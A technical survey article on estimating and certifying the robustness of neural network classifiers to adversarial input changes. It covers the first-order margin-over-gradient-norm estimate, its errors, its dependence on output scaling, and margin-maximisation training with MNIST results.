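# Linear and gradient-based estimates and guarantees of neural network robustness

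## The distance from an input to the decision boundary

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It is robust at that input if small changes to the input don't change the decision. A natural measure of this robustness is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision, which is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface that separates one predicted class from another. This distance has a short formula for linear classifiers but not for deep networks, so researchers use substitutes based on the gradient, the list of rates at which the network's output changes as each input coordinate changes. Matyasko and Chau (2017) estimated the distance by treating the network as linear near the input. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*,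 bounded the size of the gradient in a ball around the input and derived from that bound a radius within which the decision cannot change.

Interest in this distance grew after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small to see can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of 0.063 per pixel was enough to reduce a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 per pixel, which makes the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reviews theory that explains this gap by showing that, with $d$ input coordinates, the distance to the boundary in a random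 direction is of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for nearby boundary points around 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A conventionally trained network's accuracy fell from 95.25% to 51.43% when each image could move by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. A network whose training included adversarial examples started lower, at 90.83%, but kept 79.93% at 0.25 and 65.4% at 0.5. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the boundary as close in a "few" directions and farther away in most, but "few" is relative to thousands of dimensions. When Paiton and colleagues moved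 images along the tenth in a series of mutually perpendicular directions, a shift of 0.25 still cut the conventional network's accuracy to 10.48%.

Test accuracy does not measure how far inputs are from the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues give a toy example with images of vertical and horizontal stripes, where the vertical images are also very slightly brighter than the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by brightness alone, but a faint, uniform change in brightness then flips its decision.

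### Scores and margins

Let the input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers and let there be $K$ classes. For each class $j$ the network computes a score $f_j(x)$, its logit, which a later step may turn into a probability. The predicted class $c$ is the one with the highest score. For each rival class $j$ the margin function is

$$g_j(x') = f_c(x') - f_j(x'),$$

where $x'$ may be any input while $c$ stays fixed at the class predicted for the original $x$. At $x$ itself every margin is positive. Where $g_j$ reaches zero, class $j$ has drawn level with $c$.

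*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. With three or more classes, a tie between lower-scoring classes doesn't put an input on the boundary. For example, if cat and dog tie at 2 while horse scores 5, the prediction is horse at that input and at those immediately around it.

### The minimal perturbation problem

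Write $\delta$ for the change to the input. The boundary distance at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta).$$

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for one chosen target class and measured the change by its Euclidean length, while Hein and Andriushchenko allowed any other class and a family of norms. Both also required $x+\delta$ to be a valid image, with each pixel between 0 and 1. Removing that requirement allows more changes, so the minimum cannot increase. A lower bound proved without the requirement therefore also holds with it.

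The constraint holds as soon as any one rival reaches $c$. It is an "or" over $K-1$ conditions, and the cheapest way to meet at least one of several conditions is the cheapest of the separate ways:

$$d(x) = \min_{j \neq c} d_j(x), \qquad d_j(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : g_j(x+\delta) \le 0\}.$$

Taking the minimum of the distances $d_j$ also excludes ties that are not on the decision boundary. Suppose that at the nearest point where $j$ ties with $c$, a third class $k$ outscores both. Then $g_k$ is positive at $x$ and negative at that point. Because the scores are continuous, $g_k$ is zero somewhere on the straight line between the two points, so $d_k$ is smaller than $d_j$. The runner-up at $x$ need not be the rival with the nearest boundary. For example, a margin of 2 that shrinks by 1 per unit of movement reaches zero after 2 units, while a margin of 3 that shrinks by 3 per unit reaches zero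 after 1.

Finding the nearest input at which rival class $j$ scores at least as high as the predicted class means minimising a norm over a set of inputs. The norm is convex, so the problem is convex if the set is too, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a linear classifier the set is a half-space, which is convex, so finding the distance takes $K-1$ easy problems, one for each rival class. For a network the set can bend inwards or split into separate pieces. A search that improves its candidate by small steps may then stop at a boundary point that is closest only in its own neighbourhood. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) saw this happen on a small MNIST network in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, where gradient descent sometimes moved away from the true nearest point at first and converged to a more distant one. For networks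 made of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$, the exact problem is NP-hard in general.

### Norms and dual norms

Three norms cover most of the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

Different norms favour different changes. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the smallest $l_\infty$ change alters every pixel slightly, the smallest $l_1$ change is concentrated in a few pixels, and the $l_2$ change lies in between. Distances in different norms must be converted before they can be compared. A change with $l_\infty$ norm 8/255, a common test radius for CIFAR-10, can have an $l_2$ norm as large as 1.74, far above the $l_2$ norm of 0.5 at which Paiton and colleagues' conventional network had no accuracy left.

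To turn a slope into a distance one has to know how much a change of given size can do to a linear function. If $w$ is the vector of slopes, the effect of $\delta$ is the inner product $\langle w, \delta\rangle$. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest value this product can take when $\delta$ has norm at most 1; El Ghaoui, in *Dual Norm*, a textbook page, gives the definition in this form. For the norms above it leads to Hölder's inequality,

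$$|\langle w, \delta \rangle| \le \|\delta\|_p \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $l_2$ norm is its own dual, and $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ are dual to each other. As an example, consider a linear margin function of two input coordinates, with slopes $w = (3, 4)$ and a current value of 14. The table shows how fast a change measured in each norm can reduce the margin.

| Norm of the change | Most effective change of size 1 | Fall in the margin (dual norm of $w$) | Distance to zero margin |
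|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 2 |
| $l_2$ | $(-0.6, -0.8)$ | $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ | 2.8 |
| $l_1$ | $(0, -1)$ | $\max(3,4) = 4$ | 3.5 |

Each distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the slopes. By Hölder's inequality, no shorter change can reach the boundary, and the change in the second column reaches it when scaled to this length. The distance is exact for a linear function. For a network, the same formula with the slopes at $x$ gives a first-order estimate.

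### Score gaps and distances

The word "margin" can mean either a gap between scores or a distance between inputs. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that "the two are very different". The score gap can be computed in one pass through the network, while the input distance is intractable. The score gap also has no fixed scale. Multiplying every logit by ten makes every gap ten times larger but doesn't move the decision boundary or change any input's distance to it.

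Within a single network, the gap between the top two logits can still indicate which inputs are closer to the decision boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether ranking inputs by this gap gives the same order as ranking them by distance. They took networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and approximated the distance for each of 10,000 test images with an attack, a search for a small change that alters the decision. The two rankings agreed well for most of the networks, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the relation was clearly weaker for two. The gap can therefore flag fragile decisions in a network that has passed such a check, but it only ranks the inputs and does not give a robustness radius.

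Even when the network's slope is limited, an input with a larger gap can be closer to the boundary. Suppose the gap can change by at most 1 per unit of movement. One input could then have a gap of 0.9 at distance 1 from the boundary, and another a gap of 0.5 at distance 2. The limit does imply that the distance is at least the gap divided by the steepest slope, and the guarantees build on this bound.

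### Four kinds of answer

Since the exact distance is rarely available, published figures for "robustness" are of several kinds, and they license different conclusions.

| Answer | Relation to $d(x)$ | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Equal to it, up to a stated precision | The decision survives every smaller change and fails at this size |
| Guarantee (certificate) | Proved not to exceed it | No smaller change alters the decision |
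| Upper bound | At least as large, because someone has found a change of this size that alters the decision | The decision fails at this size; smaller changes remain an open matter |
| Estimate | Can lie on either side | Nothing certain about this input |

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and a better search can give a tighter one. The accuracies that Paiton and colleagues measured are also upper bounds, so a better search on the same images could lower the 51.43% at distance 0.1 but not raise it. A weak search can make a network seem more robust than it is. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that after long training, many inputs far from the boundary had gradients so close to zero that the computer returned zero, which made a one-step attack that follows the gradient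 much less effective there.

A guarantee is a lower bound on the distance, so it never overstates robustness, but it can be too small to be useful, since zero is a valid guarantee for every input. The true distance lies between a guarantee and an upper bound, and an exact method closes the gap. Carlini and colleagues did this with a complete verifier, which, given enough time, either proves that no input within a given radius changes the decision or finds one that does. They started with the interval from zero to the distance found by an attack, and halved it repeatedly until it was narrower than 0.001.

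Estimates need the most care, especially those that are usually too small and so look cautious. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER, which divides the margin by an estimate of the steepest slope near the input, based on gradients at randomly sampled points. The score would be a guarantee if it used the true steepest slope. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample by adding a rounding step in front of a fragile network that snaps each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network works almost as before and is about as fragile, but its output is now flat nearly everywhere and jumps only at the edges between levels. Random samples almost surely land on the flat parts, so the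 measured slope is zero and the score indicates extreme robustness. The score still fails if the jumps are replaced with very steep ramps, so that a steepest slope does exist.

The counterexample is contrived, but its logic also applies to ordinary networks. Suppose an estimate fell below the true distance on 990 of 1,000 test inputs and above it on the other ten. A user with a new input cannot tell which group it belongs with, and an adversary who can choose the input will look for one like the ten. Halving the estimate would probably reduce the number of overestimates, but it would not prove that none remain. Such an estimate may still be adequate for comparing two networks or for finding the weakest inputs in a large set.

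### The tightness ratio

The tightness ratio measures how good an estimate or bound is. It is the estimate or bound divided by the boundary distance, so 1 is perfect. A guarantee has a ratio of at most 1, an upper bound has a ratio of at least 1, and an estimate may fall on either side. Carlini and colleagues tested upper bounds from an attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. In the $l_\infty$ norm, the verifier finished 38 of 90 attempts. On those 38, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038, a ratio of about 1.1. In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. The finished attempts were probably the easier ones, since the average over all 90 was 0.061, using the best value found where the verifier ran out of time.

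For larger networks the true distance is usually unknown, so the denominator has to be the smallest known upper bound on it. When this bound exceeds the true distance, it makes a guarantee look looser than it is. A ratio above 1 proves that an estimate is too large, but an estimate with a ratio below 1 may also be too large, because the true distance may be smaller than the bound.

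## The first-order estimate: margin divided by gradient norm

The first-order estimate applies the exact distance formula for linear functions to a network, using the margin and the margin's gradient at the input. Backpropagation finds this gradient with about as much computation as a few predictions, so the estimate can be computed even for networks far too large for exact methods.

### Derivation

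Fix a rival class $j$. For a small change $\delta$, each score is roughly its current value plus the effect of its slopes at $x$:

$$f_c(x+\delta) \approx f_c(x) + \langle \delta, \nabla f_c(x)\rangle, \qquad f_j(x+\delta) \approx f_j(x) + \langle \delta, \nabla f_j(x)\rangle.$$

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the condition for a tie between the linearised scores. Write $w = \nabla g_j(x) = \nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)$ for the gradient of the margin function. The condition then becomes

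$$\langle w, \delta \rangle = -g_j(x),$$

so the change has to lower the linearised margin by exactly its current value. Only the difference between the two gradients matters. A change in brightness that raises both scores equally does nothing to the margin, however steep each score is on its own.

The remaining task is to find the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies this condition. Hölder's inequality gives

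$$g_j(x) = |\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|\delta\|_p \, \|w\|_q,$$

so any change that produces a tie has norm at least $g_j(x)/\|w\|_q$. To show that this is the minimum and not just a bound, one has to exhibit a change of that length. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, the change with coordinates

$$\delta_i = -\frac{g_j(x)}{\|w\|_q^q}\,|w_i|^{q-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

produces the tie and has exactly the required norm. For $p=2$ it is $-g_j(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$, a step straight against the gradient. In the $l_\infty$ norm every coordinate moves by the same amount, each against the sign of its slope. In the $l_1$ norm only the coordinate with the steepest slope moves. The first-order estimate for class $j$ is therefore

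$$\hat d_j(x) = \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q} = \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_q},$$

and the estimate for the input is the smallest of these over all rivals, $\hat d(x) = \min_{j\neq c}\hat d_j(x)$.

With the slopes $(3,4)$ of the earlier linear example and a margin of 10, the estimate is 2 in the $l_2$ norm, 1.43 in the $l_\infty$ norm and 2.5 in the $l_1$ norm. The corresponding $l_2$ change is $(-1.2, -1.6)$, which lowers the linearised margin by $3 \times 1.2 + 4 \times 1.6 = 10$. The gap between the estimates grows with the number of coordinates. If all 3,072 slopes of a small colour image had the same size, the $l_2$ estimate would be about 55 times the $l_\infty$ estimate.

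The derivation places no limits on the coordinates. If the two coordinates in the example were pixels between 0 and 1, the linearised margin could fall by at most $3+4=7$, so no valid image would reach the linearised boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms that use the same linear approximation but keep pixels within their limits, and these run in time of order $d \log d$.

### Linear classifiers and the support vector machine

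For a linear classifier, with scores $f_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j$, the approximations at the start of the derivation are equalities, so the estimate is the exact distance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the inputs that a linear classifier assigns to class $c$ as a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, where each face is part of the boundary with one rival class. The shortest path out of the region crosses the nearest face. For a network, the region has curved sides, and the estimate is the distance to the nearest face of the polyhedron defined by the linear approximations of the scores at $x$.

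Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee equals the first-order estimate for linear classifiers. Its denominator is the largest gradient norm in a ball around $x$, whereas the estimate uses only the gradient norm at $x$. These norms are equal for a linear function because its gradient is the same everywhere.

Elsayed and colleagues show that the formula includes, as a special case, the margin of the support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes with the flat surface farthest from its nearest training points. With two classes the margin function is $g(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$, and the distance of $x$ from the surface is $|g(x)|/\|w\|_2$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive constant leaves this distance unchanged, so the support vector machine fixes the scale by requiring $|g(x)| \ge 1$ at every training point, with equality at the nearest ones. The smallest distance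 is then $1/\|w\|_2$, which training can maximise by minimising $\|w\|_2$.

### History of the formula

Two groups published the formula for neural networks in November 2015. One was Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), who wanted a fast way to generate adversarial examples for training. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* derives the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient and gives the best change for the $l_2$, $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ norms. It also proves that if you find the smallest change needed to reach each rival class, the smallest of these is the smallest change that alters the linearised classifier's decision.

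Huang and colleagues then tested this direction on an MNIST network with 99.1% validation accuracy, moving the images by $l_2$ distances of up to 4 and recording the accuracy that remained. Steps in the direction given by the formula reduced accuracy slightly more than steps along the gradient of the training loss, and far more than steps along the signs of that gradient. The formula needs the gradients of all $K$ outputs, which they estimated takes $K$ times as much computation as the loss gradient, so they used the loss gradient in training. Checking only the highest-scoring rivals saves computation, but leaving out a rival can only raise the minimum.

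Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard designed their DeepFool algorithm to measure robustness. At each step, it computes the first-order estimate at the current point and applies the corresponding change, repeating until the decision changes. They note that with two classes this is a version of Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by following its tangent. They describe their search as greedy and don't claim that it finds the smallest change. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) point out that each step solves the linearised problem exactly, but that no theory at the time bounded the resulting error for an individual input.

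Elsayed and colleagues derived the formula again in 2018 as part of a training method. They acknowledge that Huang and colleagues had derived it earlier and independently, and they credit two pairs of researchers, Matyasko and Chau, and Hein and Andriushchenko, with similar linearisations in 2017. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) still uses the formula to measure how far inputs lie from the boundary between two classes, as part of a study of how storing a network at lower numerical precision affects its decisions.

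### Errors in both directions

The estimate does not account for how a network's slopes change as the input moves. Three margin functions of a single coordinate $t$, each with the input at $t=0$, illustrate the possible effects.

| Margin function | Margin at 0 | Slope at 0 | Estimate | True distance | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4-(1+t)^2$ | 3 | $-2$ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $e^{-t}-e^{-3}$ | 0.95 | $-1$ | 0.95 | 3 | 0.32 |
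| $1-\max(0,\,t-1)$ | 1 | 0 | infinite | 2 | infinite |

The first margin falls faster the farther the input moves. A straight line with the initial slope reaches zero at a distance of 1.5, but the margin itself reaches zero at 1. The second margin falls more and more slowly. At the estimated distance of 0.95, it is still about a third of its starting value, and it reaches zero only after another two units.

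The first two examples follow a general rule that holds for any number of coordinates and any norm. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so if the margin function is convex, no change shorter than the estimate can bring it to zero, and the estimate is a valid guarantee against that rival. If the margin is concave, it never lies above its tangent, so it is zero or negative by the end of the estimated step, and the estimate is an upper bound. The margin of a trained network is usually neither convex nor concave, and its slopes at one point do not determine how it bends elsewhere.

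The third function is flat at the input and starts to fall only at $t=1$. A network with a single ReLU unit can compute it. The estimate divides by zero here, so *Boundary-Aware Quantization* defines its first-order distance only where the gradient is not zero. Excluding exact zeros does not solve the problem. If the margin also falls by 0.001 per unit from the start, the estimate is 1,000 while the true distance remains just under 2. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant, such as $10^{-6}$, to the denominator to avoid numerical problems, which would give an estimate of a million on the flat example.

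For smooth functions, the second derivative along the path shows which error to expect. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) analyses the $l_2$ step in a different setting, where the gradient suggests how a rejected person's data would have to change for a classifier to accept them. To leading order, the step reaches the other side exactly when the margin falls at an increasing rate along the path. In Yueksel's small networks trained without special regularisation, the step reached the boundary for every rejected case in a German credit dataset but only 0.3% of those in Adult, a dataset on incomes.

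The second derivative also allows a correction. Let $a$ be the size of the slope at the input and $\kappa$ the rate at which the fall accelerates. Replacing the straight line with a parabola changes the estimate to

$$\frac{2\hat d}{1+\sqrt{1+2\kappa \hat d/a}}.$$

In the first example $\hat d = 1.5$, $a=2$ and $\kappa=2$, so the corrected value is $3/(1+2)=1$, which is exact because that margin is a parabola. In the second example $\kappa=-1$ and the number under the root is negative. The parabola turns upwards before it reaches zero, so it gives no distance. The correction does not help on a ReLU network, because the network is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The estimate is also wrong in the third example, even though the curvature at $t=0$ is zero.

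A fixed safety factor cannot remove both kinds of error. Yueksel proves this for every rule that uses only the margin and its gradient at the input. Take two margins that both start at 1 with slope $-1$,

$$1 - t - 0.2t^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - t + 0.2t^2.$$

The first margin reaches zero at 0.85 and the second at 1.38, while the first-order estimate is 1 for both. Any rule that uses only the margin and gradient at one point must return the same number for both. A number small enough to be a guarantee for the first margin is at least 0.53 too small for the second. With a stronger bend than 0.2, the first margin could reach zero arbitrarily close to the starting point. The margin and gradient at a single point therefore cannot guarantee any positive distance without a known limit on how the gradient can change.

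### The nearest boundary may lie in another direction

So far the comparison has followed the direction of the gradient, but the boundary distance allows every direction. Consider a margin of two coordinates,

$$g(u,v) = 1 - 0.1u - v^2,$$

with the input at the origin. The gradient there is $(-0.1, 0)$, so the $l_2$ estimate is 10, and a step of length 10 along $u$ ends exactly on the boundary. Along that line the estimate is perfect. However, a step of length 1 along $v$ also reaches the boundary, and the true distance is just under 1. At the origin the margin has no slope in the $v$ direction, so the gradient carries no information about this route.

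A user can run one extra prediction at the end of the estimated step to check whether the decision has changed. If it has, the step is a successful attack and its length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If it hasn't, the estimate may still be too large, because a shorter change in another direction may succeed. Yueksel also distinguishes the first crossing along the gradient from the nearest point of the boundary, which is at least as close. Brau and colleagues argue that the gradient direction is a good guide when the input is close to the boundary, because the gradient at the input then nearly matches the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

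### Dependence on the output used

The estimate also depends on the choice of scores. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't change it, because the score gap and its gradient both grow tenfold. Other transformations do change it, even when they leave every decision the same.

The most important case is the conversion of logits into probabilities. With two classes and a logit margin $g$, the softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier, gives the predicted class the probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The difference between the two probabilities is

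$$P = \tanh(g/2), \qquad \text{with gradient} \qquad \nabla P = \frac{\nabla g}{2\cosh^2(g/2)}.$$

$P$ is zero exactly where $g$ is, so both describe the same boundary. Dividing $P$ by the dual norm of its gradient gives

$$\frac{P}{\|\nabla P\|_q} = \frac{2\sinh(g/2)\cosh(g/2)}{\|\nabla g\|_q} = \frac{\sinh g}{\|\nabla g\|_q} = \frac{\sinh g}{g}\,\hat d.$$

Using probabilities therefore multiplies the estimate by $\sinh(g)/g$. The factor is 1.18 at $g=1$, about 15 at $g=5$ and about 1,100 at $g=10$. It grows because probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so their slopes shrink as the network becomes more confident. A margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, which is not unusual for a trained classifier.

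With three or more classes, using probabilities instead of logits can also change the direction of the step, because every probability depends on all the logits. The gradient of $p_c - p_j$ includes the gradients of the other classes' logits. It has the same direction as the gradient of $f_c - f_j$ on the boundary between $c$ and $j$, where the two probabilities are equal. Log-probabilities avoid this problem because $\log p_c - \log p_j$ equals $f_c - f_j$.

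Published descriptions differ on which output to linearise. Huang and colleagues linearise the softmax output. When they use the formula in training, they rescale the resulting change to a preset length, so an inflated length does no harm there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define DeepFool for any set of scores in which the highest score determines the class, but *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* describes the same algorithm as linearising class probabilities. Two people could compute the "DeepFool step" on the same network and image and get lengths that differ by a factor of 15.

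The gradient of the training loss has a similar weakness. For two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the logit margin's gradient multiplied by $-(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. At a margin of 20, this factor is about two billionths in magnitude. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* attributes the vanishing loss gradients it found far from the boundary to the network function levelling off there. But the loss gradient can be tiny even where the logits have not levelled off, so a first-order estimate from the logits may still be finite and moderate at such points.

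Probabilities are one case of a wider problem. Let $\psi$ be any smooth, strictly increasing function with $\psi(0)=0$, and replace the margin $g$ with $\psi(g)$. In a two-class problem every decision stays the same, but, as Yueksel shows, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\psi(g)}{\psi'(g)\,\|\nabla g\|_q}$$

wherever $\psi'(g)$ is positive. Cubing the margin, for example, divides the estimate by three. Only multiplication by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged at every score. On three datasets, Yueksel applied a range of such transformations to trained classifiers and could move the share of successful one-step changes all the way from 0 to 1 without altering a single decision.

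Still, a good reason to prefer logits is that they give the exact distance for a linear classifier, while probabilities overestimate it by a factor of $\sinh(g)/g$. For a network, neither choice is exact in general, and some other transformation may give a better estimate. In the second curved example, the transformation $\psi(s) = 3 + \ln(s + e^{-3})$ turns the margin into the straight line $3-t$, so the estimate becomes exactly 3. But finding that transformation requires knowing the shape of the curve all the way to the boundary.

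## Training for a larger linearised margin: Matyasko and Chau and later work

The first-order estimate can also serve as a training target, because the margin and its gradient both depend on the network's weights. A training algorithm can adjust the weights until the estimate is large at every training image, but the true distance to the boundary does not necessarily grow with it.

Each training input is labelled with its correct class $y$, so the margin function used in training, $g_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$, compares a rival class $j$ with the correct class rather than the predicted one. It is negative wherever the rival scores higher than the correct class.

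### From the support vector machine to deep networks

A support vector machine finds the shortest slope vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. When no flat surface separates the two classes, it replaces the margin requirement with a penalty, the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-g(x))$. This loss is zero for margins of 1 or more and grows in proportion to any shortfall. A deep network has no single slope vector, because its slope vector varies with the input.

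Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, proposed an objective that generalises the support vector machine's to deep networks. They reported that it improved robustness and reduced overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also showed that it is equivalent to robust optimisation, which chooses the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss $L$ after the worst allowed change to each training input:

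$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) described the equivalence more narrowly, as an equivalence with "the margin loss", and likened it to a known result for support vector machines. Matyasko's doctoral thesis, *Towards deep neural networks robust to adversarial examples*, also lists the proof among its contributions. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) include the 2017 method among those that estimate the distance to the boundary with a first-order approximation.

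The usual alternative, adversarial training, attacks the current network, adds the altered images to the training data and updates the weights as if those images were fixed. But changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. According to the reference code for the 2017 method, which the GitHub user aam-at posted as *Margin Maximization for Robust Classification*, margin maximisation differs from adversarial training by taking into account how the worst alteration depends on the weights.

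### The hinge-loss identity

A short derivation shows how an equivalence of this kind can arise. Take two classes, so that there is one margin function $g$, and replace it near $x$ with its linear approximation $g(x) + \langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle$. The hinge loss never decreases when the margin falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers the approximated margin most. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size $\epsilon$ can lower it by at most $\epsilon\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$, and some change achieves this. Therefore

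$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - g(x) - \langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle\bigr) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - g(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_q\bigr).$$

Computing the left side requires searching over all allowed changes. The right side is the ordinary hinge loss with one added term, $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient.

For example, suppose the slopes are $(3,4)$ and the margin is 2, so the unaltered input has no hinge loss. An $l_\infty$ change of size 0.2 can lower the margin by as much as $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$, to 0.6, so the worst loss is 0.4. An $l_2$ change of the same size can lower it by at most $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, so the worst loss is still zero.

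The right side is zero exactly when $g(x) \ge 1 + \epsilon\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$. Dividing by the gradient norm shows that the first-order estimate is then at least $\epsilon + 1/\|\nabla g(x)\|_q$. So if training brings the penalised loss to zero, the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$ at every training input.

With several rival classes, the identity still holds if the loss uses only the worst rival, because the maximum over rivals and the maximum over input changes can be taken in either order. If the loss adds up the hinge losses of all rivals, the sum of the penalised terms is only an upper bound. The change that most increases the hinge loss for one rival usually isn't the one that most increases it for another, and an attacker has to choose a single change.

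For a linear classifier, the approximation and the identity are both exact. *On Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives a closed form for the worst-case hinge loss under any norm, and another for the logistic loss. For a two-layer network, the paper reduces the problem to a difference of convex functions but doesn't give a closed form.

The penalty sits inside the hinge here, whereas the support vector machine adds its penalty on the slopes outside. The outside version appears when all $n$ training points share one budget, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_p \le B$. For a linear classifier with slopes $w$, each unit of the budget can raise the total loss by at most $\|w\|_q$. If at least one training point has a margin of 1 or less, an attacker who spends the whole budget on that point achieves this rate. The worst total loss is then

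$$\sum_i \max(0,\,1-g(x_i)) + B\,\|w\|_q.$$

A penalty on the length of the slope vector is therefore itself a form of protection against altered inputs.

### Only the linear approximation is protected

For a real network, the left side of the identity has to contain $g(x+\delta)$ in place of its linear approximation, and the two sides are then no longer equal. A margin function that is flat at the input, like the earlier ReLU example, shows how far apart they can be:

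$$g(t) = 1 - 10\max(0,\; t-0.2).$$

At the input $t=0$ the margin is 1 and the slope is zero, so for $\epsilon = 1$ the penalised hinge loss is zero and training cannot reduce it further. But the margin falls to zero at $t=0.3$, and at $t=1$, which is still within the allowed radius, the margin is $-7$ and the hinge loss is 8.

Training can make such cases more common. It can reduce the penalised loss either by moving the boundary away from the training inputs or by flattening the margin at those inputs while leaving steep drops nearby. The loss can reward either change because it uses only the margin and gradient at the inputs. An estimate that is fairly accurate for an ordinary network may therefore be much too large for a network trained to increase it. Checking this requires attacking the trained network with a method that doesn't depend on the same approximation.

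### Results on MNIST

In their 2018 paper, Matyasko and Chau retested the 2017 method as a baseline for a new defence that trains a second network, a critic, to tell altered images from real ones. They used a network with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,200 units and a small convolutional network, LeNet-5. For each test image, they searched for the shortest $l_2$ change that alters the decision, using DeepFool and a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner that optimises the change directly. The table gives the average length of the change divided by the length of the image, over ten training runs. Virtual adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training that needs no labels.

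| Training method | Fully connected: test error | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | LeNet-5: test error | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.46% | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.64% | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Adversarial training | 0.90% | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.55% | 0.215 | 0.191 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.84% | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.60% | 0.225 | 0.195 |
| Margin maximisation (2017) | 0.84% | 0.262 | 0.230 | 0.54% | 0.248 | 0.225 |
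| Adversary critic (2018) | 1.18% | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.93% | 0.288 | 0.278 |

Margin maximisation doubled the distance found by DeepFool on the fully connected network and also lowered the test error. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which found shorter changes in every case, the distance grew by a factor of 1.85. DeepFool's changes were about 6% longer than Carlini and Wagner's on the ordinarily trained networks but 9% to 15% longer after the three established defences, so part of the apparent gain under DeepFool came from its search becoming less accurate. All these distances are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might shrink the gain further.

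The adversarial training in this comparison used a fast one-step attack, so it is a weak baseline. In the original 2017 comparison, according to the notes with the reference code, virtual adversarial training used all 60,000 MNIST training images while the other methods used only 50,000.

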